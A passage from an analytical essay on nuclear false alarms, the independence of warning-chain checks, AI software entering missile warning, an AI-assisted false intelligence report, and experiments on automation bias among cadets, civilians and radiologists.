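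Two days after the Mount Hebo alarm, Odom told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that the cause was still undetermined. Investigators had found no evidence of a malfunction. A falling Soviet space object was one possibility, but further work had made it look "less probable," and the software should have been able to distinguish such an object from a missile. Odom thought they might never be certain of the cause.

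A year later, Hart and Goldwater listed the cause as a rocket body in low orbit, with no qualification. A caption in the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* also gives a space object as the cause. Investigators may have found better evidence in the meantime. If not, someone dropped the doubt to fit the incident into one line of a list.

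Marsh's thesis contains a plainer error of the same type. Its summary of the Threat Assessment Conferences of 1978 to 1980 states that in each case the sensor site had "absolutely no indication of a launch." That is true of the June 1980 chip fault, but it can't be true of Mount Hebo, where the radar produced the report, or of the Kuril launches, which were real. A reader with only this summary would think that a phone call to the site had always been enough to expose a false alarm.

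The Kuril memo is a smaller but better example, because it contains two versions of the same event. In the main text, Odom told Brzezinski that the officers might have avoided the conference, and that he had "heard enough on the line" to think the conference prudent. The memo also contains an item for a daily report, which presumably went further up. In that item, NORAD and the Pentagon simply "decided that a threat assessment was appropriate." The item is accurate, but a reader could not tell from it that the decision had been close.

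Nothing depended on these omissions, and the people who made them were writing after the danger had passed. But they show that a doubt can be lost without anyone hiding it or being careless. Odom's remark also suggests a partial remedy. He could judge the conference better because he was on the line than he could have from the report, and a leader who hears officers argue may pick up hesitation that no rating would convey.

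### Why a leader may be right to defer

Staff filter warnings to make the ones that reach a leader more believable. A crew sees every glint of sunlight and every piece of falling debris, so it should start by assuming that an alarm is false. A president sees only the alarms that several groups of specialists have failed to explain away. If those groups are good at their work, a president would be wrong to be as suspicious as Petrov was.

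Marsh makes a strong version of this argument, concluding that the president "can be virtually assured of making the correct response decision" if the United States fires only when two types of sensor have confirmed an attack.

Nobody knows the true figures, but an invented example shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose that one alarm in 100,000 is a real attack, and that each layer of staff passes on 99 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of false alarms. Out of ten million alarms, 100 would be real.

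| Checks so far | Real attacks left | False alarms left | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| One layer | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| Two independent layers | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Three independent layers | 97 | 10 | 91% |
| Two layers reading the same faulty display | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |

This applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. A layer that passes 99 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of false alarms multiplies the odds of a real attack by 99. The odds begin at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to about 1 to 1,000 after one layer and about 1 to 10 after two. That is a chance of about 9 percent, still a poor basis for firing nuclear missiles. But it is thousands of times higher than the chance when the crew sees the alarm, so the same attitude toward alarms cannot suit both the crew and the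 leader.

In the last row, both layers read the same faulty display, so the second cannot catch what the first missed. It passes everything it receives, and the chance stays at 0.1 percent. Whether or not the layers shared a display, the president would hear that two groups of officers had looked at the alarm and believed it.

This matters even if the layers share only some of their mistakes. Suppose the second layer usually does its own check but goes along with the first one time in ten. The chance that an alarm passing both layers is a real attack then falls from 9 percent to about 0.9 percent. The second layer would not have properly checked more than nine in ten of the false alarms that reached the president. Good filters remove nearly all the mistakes that a second look can catch, so the mistakes that remain are mostly shared.

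The historical counts support only part of the example. The 999 possible threats led to six Threat Assessment Conferences, a rate of 0.6 percent, which is close to the example's invented 1 percent. The rate for the final step is much less certain. None of the six became a Missile Attack Conference, but even a true rate of 39 percent would produce none in six cases one time in twenty. As with the crews, we can't tell from the record how the layers would treat a real attack.

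### Which errors the layers share

Marsh's confidence in the system depends on a calculation that assumes the layers are independent. Two layers are independent when a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely.

Marsh took the Threat Assessment Conferences as evidence of roughly one serious false alarm a year. If one such alarm were enough to make the president fire, an accidental war could come after an average wait of a year. If it took two, on different types of sensor, the second would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first, which is a 30-minute missile flight less the three minutes Marsh allowed for carrying out a launch order. For alarms that arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance that the next one comes within a time k is 1 − e^(−λk), or very nearly λk when λk is small. With one alarm a year, the chance is 27 minutes divided by the 525,600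 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. The average wait for such a coincidence is 19,467 years.

Marsh considers this figure cautious because some of the coincidences would involve two sensors of the same type. But nearly all of the improvement from one year to 19,467 comes from assuming that the alarms are independent. Anything that could set off both at once would greatly shorten the wait. Marsh concedes elsewhere in the thesis that the warning system's complexity may amplify mistakes when forces are on alert, but the calculation leaves this out.

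A crisis is the most worrying shared cause. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a tense week, the intelligence might already point toward war, and a false alarm from one type of sensor could supply the second indication. Blair also wrote that NORAD worried about sabotage and jamming, and that in a nuclear crisis it would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

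A president who did not know this could easily count the crisis twice. Using the invented figures again, suppose a crisis makes a real attack a hundred times likelier, so that one alarm in 1,000 is real. A president who took "high confidence" to mean that two sensors agreed would put the chance of an attack at about 91 percent. If the rating came from one sensor and the same bad news the president had been reading all week, the correct estimate would be about 9 percent.

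Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, also used NORAD's data on false alarms but reached a very different result from Marsh's. They assumed that a severe crisis would push both superpowers into launching on warning, and estimated that a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would then occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Marsh had already criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and for treating retaliation as automatic if an alarm went unresolved for too long. The second criticism is strong, since a president can always decline to fire. But Marsh's own estimate assumes peacetime, and a false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues handle this better by modeling calm and crisis separately, with less evidence required for a top-level warning in a crisis.

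Even in calm times, whether a check is independent depends on what has gone wrong. Phoning the sensor site is an excellent test for a fault between the site and NORAD, such as the one in June 1980. It would have been useless at Mount Hebo, where the site had the same false track and checking another radar was the right test. But two radars could both track the same piece of falling debris, and staff would be wrong to take their agreement as proof of a missile.

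Officers on a conference call can share errors because they hear one another. Somebody who has just heard NORAD announce "high confidence" is no longer giving a separate opinion. Senators Hart and Goldwater touched on a related danger when they asked whether one command should both judge an attack and manage the response. Everybody they questioned thought the two jobs should stay separate. The senators recommended this too, although they noted that the question had received little or no formal study.

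Gathering more independent evidence usually takes more time. In Marsh's model of an ICBM attack, a president who acts without waiting for the second type of sensor has 20.5 minutes to decide, but only a low-confidence assessment. Waiting can reduce the time to 17.5 minutes. For a submarine-launched missile, waiting can use up all the time available to decide.

A leader's deference to the staff is therefore sound only to the extent that the layers are independent. The leader cannot tell from a confidence level which sensors contributed to it, or whether the second officer looked at anything the first had not. The president could ask whether the second source would have given a different answer if the first had been faulty. But the same staff would answer, and they may not know, just as NORAD could not see the messages it was sending in June 1980.

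## When software writes the assessment

In June 1980 NORAD's staff could not see the messages their own equipment was sending, but they could still check what the satellites and radars had detected. Software now does more of the work between the sensor and the officer. If a program combines the sensor data before anybody looks at it, the warning crew gets a finished conclusion that is hard to check, as the president always has.

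### What is in service and what is planned

The US Space Force and the Pentagon have several projects to use artificial intelligence in missile warning and tracking. According to their public descriptions, none of them issues the attack assessment, which remains the NORAD commander's job.

| Project | Task | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FORGE data processing | Turn infrared data from satellites into missile tracks | In service with one squadron since September 2025 |
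| False-track filter | Reject tracks that are not missiles before operators see them | Planned for 2025, entry into service unconfirmed |
| FORGE with ground radar | Match satellite detections with radar detections | Under development |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Combine sensor data with intelligence reports | Proposed; bids closed in September 2026 |

FORGE is the new ground system for the warning satellites. Space Operations Command, which runs the warning squadrons, announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado had accepted the data-processing software on 23 September 2025. The announcement does not mention AI, but the developer, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and credits the software with detecting more and stealthier missiles sooner. SciTec is promoting its product and has reason to use the phrase loosely. The phrase could cover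 anything from cleaning up images to judging whether a track is a missile. According to Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, whose round-the-clock watch the Space Force calls a "no-fail mission," was due to get FORGE by early 2027.

The false-track filter uses machine learning, in which software works out its rules from examples. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that the filter analyzes dozens of a track's features, such as speed and altitude, and labels it real or false. The Space Force expected to accept the filter by early 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also gives 2025 as the planned date. But Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still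 describes the filter as it stood in 2024.

The most ambitious project, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is so far only a request to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. DIU wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports, and displays the result within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably two. The software should also produce alerts with confidence scores. An analyst might have to approve each alert, a person might only supervise, or the alert might go straight into an automated process.

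The idea that any of this would feed into a nuclear attack assessment is an inference. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a missile defense tool for operators who must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. Agahi discusses it as a possible part of nuclear warning. DIU's request doesn't mention NORAD or the president.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that at the Pentagon, AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. This is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysts and missile-tracking satellites also contribute to nuclear warning. AI could therefore enter the warning chain through a project that nobody thinks of as nuclear.

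### From separate signals to one score

Suppose a satellite detects a hot plume, and a few minutes later a radar detects something rising. In the older arrangement, an officer receives two separate reports and compares them. The officer can also see if a radar that should have detected the missile has found nothing.

A fusion system compares the detections itself. It puts both on the same map and clock, calculates whether they could come from one object, and if so joins them into a single track. It then compares the track with known missiles and gives it a score. A missing radar detection, a noisy sensor, or an unusual flight path should each lower the score. An officer who sees only the score can't tell which of these lowered it, although they call for different checks.

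Colonel Stevie Medeiros, a FORGE manager, told Sodders that the change was an improvement. Crews using older technology had less data and had to "sort through it to get to the truth." Much of that data was also in separate systems, whereas FORGE will process everything centrally.

The sorting was a burden, but it was also how crews caught mistakes. The officers who recognized the November 1979 alarm as false had sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. If every command post relies on the same central software for its assessment, a mistake in that software will appear at all of them, and their agreement will not be independent confirmation.

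Anita McCorvey, whose team proposed the false-track filter, wanted to reduce what operators have to read and evaluate "so that all they have to do is make the final decision." That would put them in roughly the president's position. They could still reject an alarm, but the best reasons for doing so have usually come from the material the software would now process for them.

Fusion software can keep this material visible. DIU requires "transparent reasoning" and data provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from. An officer could then open an alert and find that no radar had contributed to it. A good display might make the missing radar more obvious than it was on the old screens. But somebody has to look, with only minutes available, and experiments on trust in machine advice give mixed evidence on whether anyone would. The safer design would also keep some sensor feeds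 outside the fusion software. After June 1980, SAC required its duty officer to compare direct sensor data with NORAD's, a check that only works if the two can differ.

A numerical score could be more informative for a leader than a one-word rating such as "medium." To be useful, the score has to be *calibrated*, so that about nine in ten alerts scored at 90 percent, for example, turn out to be real. Engineers can test this for ordinary launches, which happen often, but not for nuclear attacks on the United States, which have never happened.

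The score must also measure confidence in the right claim. The "high confidence" reported for a piece of falling debris in 1979 applied only to the radar's tracking. A fused score could mean that there is an object, that it is a missile, or that somebody is attacking. A president who hears "95 percent" could easily mistake one of these claims for another.

DIU also asks for "high-confidence notifications" about objects that are close together, in "degraded data environments." Some programs will manage this better than others, but poor data often justify only low confidence. A contractor who has to deliver high confidence anyway has an incentive to overstate it, much as officers do when their instructions require warnings to be "unambiguous."

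### What software could do better than a crew

The best argument for more automation is that crews could not compare all the incoming signals by hand, however good their judgement. The Space Force is adding many satellites in lower orbits, partly to follow hypersonic weapons, which can maneuver and are hard to track. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, another FORGE manager, told Sodders that the old system was not built for "the sheer amount of data being presented to operators."

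McCorvey's team reported in 2023 that Space Force personnel tracked more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The two figures probably measure different things, because together they would imply only about five real events a month, far below the 225 launches a month that one squadron averaged in 2024.

In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the filter removed 80 percent of the false ones and none of the real ones, according to Sodders. If it did as well in service, a crew that now sees 1,200 false tracks for each real one would see 240. The chance that any one track was real would rise from about 0.08 percent to about 0.4 percent. The crew would have much less work, but they would still be right to start by assuming that a track was false.

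The result for real tracks is harder to interpret because Sodders does not say how many the trial included. When a filter keeps all of *n* real tracks, the trial can rule out only miss rates above roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the trial had the same mix as the crews' everyday work, about 83 tracks were real, and the filter might still miss more than 3 percent of real tracks. If half the tracks were real, the trial would rule out miss rates above 0.006 percent.

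Misses would also cluster, because a filter that rejects one missile of an unfamiliar type will tend to reject all the others like it. An average miss rate could therefore badly understate the danger from a new weapon.

Agahi suggests that software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a broken sensor. Agahi thinks fault detection would be especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

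The old alarms support this, although we can only guess what software would have done in each case. A false-track filter would not have helped on 3 June 1980, because the chip corrupted messages after they had left the sensors. A program that compared outgoing messages with sensor data could have caught the error in seconds, without AI. In November 1979 the simulated missiles probably moved like real ones, so a filter that judged speed and altitude might well have accepted them. Checking them against the live sensors showed they were false, and software could have done that too.

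Petrov's alarm is a less clear case. A filter trained on many sunlight reflections might have rejected it. But Oko had been in service for only about a year, and the designers had not foreseen that particular reflection. A new system's worst faults are likely to be the ones missing from its training examples.

Automation could also give the leader more time, though probably not much. In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers spent minutes conferring. A computer that works a few seconds faster would not change that, but clearer evidence might shorten the conference. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that AI shortens the time for decisions until people have to rely on it to keep up. The leader gains time only if the military does not use up the minutes it saves.

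More sensitive software may also produce more alarms. SciTec presents greater sensitivity as a benefit, and it does help catch stealthy missiles. But Marsh cited more sensitive sensors as one reason conferences on possible threats increased after 1977. A person or another program has to explain the extra detections.

### Learning to recognize an attack that has never happened

A machine-learning system must be trained on examples, and there are none of a nuclear missile attack. Developers have missile tests, space launches and the missiles fired in regional wars. These show what a rocket looks like, but they are poor examples of an attack that might begin with jamming, decoys or explosions that blind the radars.

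Developers can simulate such attacks, and DIU lists the ability to generate synthetic data as an advantage. Simulation helps, but it reflects what its designers expect an attack to look like. Petrov had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles, and an enemy who started with five would have exploited that expectation. Software trained on the same scenario could dismiss a small, real attack as a false alarm at every command post at once.

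Agahi also argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context to tell whether a launch is a threat. This is a fair objection to a filter based on speed and altitude, but a weaker one to the system DIU wants, which would also take in intelligence reports. Such a system could have taken into account that Khrushchev was in New York in October 1960.

Giving software political context risks double counting, because the context becomes part of the score. In a crisis, alarming intelligence might raise the score for a doubtful track, and the NORAD commander and the president, who have read the same intelligence, might each count it again. NORAD's own ratings already carried this risk, but with separate reports an officer could at least notice that the second indication was only intelligence.

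### The Chinese ship report

In spring 2026 a false intelligence report written with AI, unrelated to missile warning, set American forces in motion. People along the chain mistook a machine's conclusion for ordinary staff work. The original account is *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026).

During the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Schuler (2026) relates in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined public information with classified intelligence from intercepted communications and other signals, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst had AI rewrite this conclusion in the usual format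 for intelligence reports, and the report circulated within the military.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two anonymous sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two others said that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped to produce it, and discovered the mistake about the cargo. They called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

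Accounts differ on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* (2026) credits "a special operations command analyst." This looks like a misreading, since the analyst was the one who made the mistake. In the CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), "officials dug deeper" into a report that such an analyst had put together. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a story from the AFP news agency, also credits officials.

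Nobody has publicly identified those officials or given their rank. It is also unclear how far up the report went. It circulated widely enough to set an operation in motion, and boarding a Chinese ship would presumably need a senior commander's approval, but there is no mention in these accounts of the report reaching the defense secretary or the president. The case is therefore evidence of how staff treated the report, but not of how a leader would have treated it.

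Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although what the analyst did to check the chatbot's answer is not public. It is a poor description of everyone else, because the people preparing the operation apparently did not know that AI had been involved until someone investigated. They deferred to a report in the usual format from a colleague whose job was to write such reports, and even an officer who distrusted every chatbot would have had no reason to distrust it.

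Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thought AI makes it easier to be confident, and that there is "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from." In the missile warning cases, doubt disappeared gradually as one person summarized another's work. Here a chatbot and one analyst seem to have removed nearly all of it before anyone else read the report.

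A single anonymous source said that the report "almost started a war," but several more things would have had to go wrong for a boarding to lead to war. According to Schuler, neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's requests for comment.

The officials also had more time than a president would have during a missile alarm. Because a cargo ship moves slowly, they could go back to the underlying intelligence, though they did so only just before the operation. A president would have ten minutes at most to decide, and would depend on somebody having already checked the intelligence.

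### The Minab school strike

The role of AI is more disputed in the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi. That day, the American military was using Maven, a command and targeting system made by Palantir, to help it strike about 1,000 targets.

Keating thinks outdated data in the system was the likely cause. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that officials also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). The company has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending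 a target, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. This isn't an admission of fault, because the change is sensible whether or not the software contributed to the strike.

Both sides could be partly right. Software can work as its makers intended and still give a wrong answer if its information is old. A fused missile warning would have the same weakness, and a high score would not show that the information was old.

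### What the promises of human control cover

Governments have responded to fears about AI and nuclear weapons mainly by promising that people will stay in control. Most of these promises concern the decision to launch.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House account. Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step. It would rule out a machine that launches by itself, but it does not prevent software from writing the assessment on which a president bases the decision.

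The language of November 2026 is broader but less firm. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control." Read generously, either phrase could include missile warning, but neither specifies what a person would have to do to be involved or in control.

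American law is more specific. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Its list includes how the weapons work, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions," but not attack assessments.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, went further by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" plausibly covers an attack assessment, which would mean that official policy has addressed the problem. But a later administration can change this policy without Congress, and an officer who approved a fused alert without looking at any sensor data would arguably satisfy it.

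The Pentagon also has general principles for military AI, which do apply to assessments. They require systems to be traceable and reliable, and people to use appropriate judgement. But they were in force when the analyst wrote the Chinese ship report, and CNN found that the military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, according to Schuler.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative article argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control means when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments. It proposes independent, periodic "fail-safe" reviews that take AI into account and cover nuclear weapons and related systems. Reviewers could follow a test alert from the sensor to the president's briefing and record who could still see the original data at each step. They could also introduce a deliberate error and check whether anyone notices.

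## Distance from the data and the ability to check it

Falcone and colleagues suspected that automation bias grows with distance from the original data. If so, a president should be especially prone to it. The closest thing to a measurement comes from experiments in which people judge something, get advice that is sometimes wrong, and choose whether to follow it. No published experiment of this kind appears to have tested a head of state. Most have tested people who could check the advice, so they are better evidence about warning crews than about presidents.

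### Cadets, civilians and unfamiliar aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians. The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). To match the cadets, the researchers included only civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

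Both groups did the same task, which was to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using a guide to wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from a supposed team member, and could then change their answer.

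The team member was either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst." The researchers described it either as thoroughly tested and trained for the task (high confidence) or as still being tested and trained (low confidence). They also randomized whether its advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted how often people switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. They used only the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could find the correct answer by comparing the picture with the guide.

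| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept their own answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of switching to a wrong answer, in wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because their totals include the trials in which the AI was right. The last row excludes those trials and comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, so the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

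Even these estimates probably understate how often people yield. Some participants had already chosen the wrong answer when the AI agreed with them, so they had no correct answer to give up. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 percent. If each group did as well in the real rounds, cadets abandoned a correct answer about 11 percent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about 35 percent. These figures are rough because the practice pictures were clearer and had no time limit.

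Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The figures don't support this. If half of the advice was correct, 229 trials is nearly nine in ten of the cases in which cadets received correct advice. Cadets can hardly have started with the wrong answer that often. Most of them had presumably chosen the right answer, received matching advice from the AI, and had no reason to change it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but this understates the problem, because the 45 percent figure is almost no evidence of whether either group distrusts AI.

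The result for automation bias is more solid, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, with 33 of the 236 answering both quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of the roughly 9,000 people in the earlier survey. They were also more skeptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the civilians tended to agree.

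The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many more people had used a chatbot. The cadets were all at one American academy, and the civilians lived in nine countries. The model does not adjust for either difference.

The civilians may also have been less able to check. Their 52 percent is barely better than guessing between two answers. They could see the aircraft, but many apparently couldn't identify what they saw, and a person who is guessing has little to lose by following an adviser. However, in the model, practice scores did not predict mistakes, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after the adjustment. But five practice rounds are a crude test of skill, so I would not rule skill out.

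### What a description of the adviser did

Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials with a high-confidence adviser and 4.6 percent with a low-confidence one. The difference between AI and human advice was tiny, 6.5 percent against 6.1. Civilians switched more often, but at nearly the same rate in every condition. (The paper's summary table gives higher overall rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, so the comparisons are safer to use than the levels.)

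Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets trust advisers for the right reasons. Given what the cadets knew, it made sense to give more weight to a tested source. But the researchers had randomized the accuracy of the advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. The cadets were responding to a description and had no record of past performance to check it against.

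A president who hears "high confidence" is in a similar position, but NORAD's rating is easier to misread because it describes a particular possible attack, whereas confidence in the experiment described the adviser's preparation. A command with an excellent record can still have poor evidence on a given night, and a president who trusts the command may not notice.

The cadets responded only slightly differently to AI and human advice. If leaders react the same way, telling them that software produced a warning assessment would not make them much more careful. They would want to know how well the software had been tested.

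### When the answer is hard to check

In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their count of automation bias because participants could not verify the answer by eye. These rounds are the most interesting ones for the question of what happens further up the chain.

Horowitz and Kahn did include them in the nine-country analysis. Across all rounds with advice, people switched 23 percent of the time. They switched more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points with AI advice and 4.1 points with human advice. So people deferred more to both AI and human advisers when they could see less.

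The effect is small, and hiding the feature may not be the only cause. The harder rounds always came after the easier ones, when participants may have been tired, and their difficulty came partly from the time limit. Participants could also still see two of the three features, while a president would see none of them.

Deferring more in these rounds may have been reasonable. A well-tested adviser's opinion that an aircraft is hostile should count for more when you can't see the tail than when you can. Deferring becomes a mistake when people trust the adviser more than its accuracy justifies, which is harder to notice when the evidence is hidden.

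People who did better in practice were less willing to follow the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent of those who got every round right. When the advice came from a high-confidence human analyst, people switched about 24 percent of the time however well they had done in practice. This is one comparison among many and needs to be replicated. If it holds, people who know their subject resist a machine more readily than they resist a well-trained colleague. That would matter for a president, who would hear the assessment from an officer even if software had done most of the analysis.

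Horowitz and Kahn also found that a little knowledge of AI can increase reliance on it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with some, and 16 percent among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

There are two reasons for caution. Half of the advice was right, so switching was not always an error. The fall at the top of the scale also depends on few people, because three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86. Still, a short briefing on AI may not make a leader more critical, and it could move the leader from suspicion to misplaced trust.

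Medical research more directly supports the idea that people defer to systems that are hard to check. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe a review by Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that people are more likely to trust an automated system too much when it is harder to verify what the system is doing. Lyell and Coiera attributed this to mental effort, because checking takes attention and people who are already overloaded skip it. They also found that very accurate systems encourage excessive trust because users stop expecting mistakes.

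*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that seems to point the other way. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions led people to make more automation-bias errors. But a complex task can still be easy to check. Even if a patient takes eight drugs, a reference work may show within a minute whether two of them are dangerous together. The experiment is a reason to doubt that complexity alone causes deference, but it doesn't show what happens when people have nothing to look up.

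### People who could look and still followed

People do not always use the evidence they have. In a related prescribing experiment, fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when the software gave wrong advice than when they had no software.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy among the least experienced radiologists was 79.7 percent with correct suggestions and 19.8 percent with wrong ones. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent.

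The radiologists had the image in front of them and were trained to read it, yet wrong advice affected them far more than it affected the cadets. This may be partly because a mammogram is more ambiguous than a wing tip. The order of events probably also mattered. The cadets committed to an answer before they heard any advice, which gave them something to defend, while the radiologists judged each image with the suggestion already in view.

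Petrov was somewhere in between. He saw the computer's warning first, but he knew the system well enough to form an opinion of it. A president, like the radiologists, receives an assessment before he can form an independent view of the evidence, but he has no image to check it against.

A small survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis comes closer to the subject. Its 113 participants read about five invented nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, and participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned what North Korea had done.

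In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially alarming, but the AI gave a 67 percent chance of attack and recommended a strike. Among people who had seen the AI perform well four times, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 9.1 percent of those who had seen it make one glaring mistake in an earlier crisis and 8.8 percent of those who had no AI advice.

The percentages and the total are consistent with launches by 11 of 35 people in one group, 3 of 34 in another and 4 of 44 in the third, so the whole effect depends on about eight people. Most participants said they had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so the experiment can't show that people trusted the AI because it was an AI. Striking first because of a forecast is also a different decision from responding to missiles that NORAD says are already in the air.

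The third group's result is still worth following up. Seeing one bad failure seems to have made people check the indicators again. A president who has never seen the warning system fail has had the same kind of experience as the group that launched most often. An exercise with a convincing false alarm might help and would be cheap.

Attaching an explanation to the verdict is a less promising remedy. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 recent studies and concluded that explanations often make an AI system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Highly technical explanations can increase misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti think it works better to make users check for themselves. The prescribing researchers were less hopeful, writing that attempts to encourage verification had produced little success. A president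 may not even have anything to check the verdict against, because a list of reasons supplied by the same software or the same staff is not a second source.

### Professionals who ignore good advice

People who work in national security can also make the opposite mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) recruited 70 national security professionals, mostly US government employees and contractors, and 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, one of them about whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. They then saw advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people, and could revise their estimates.

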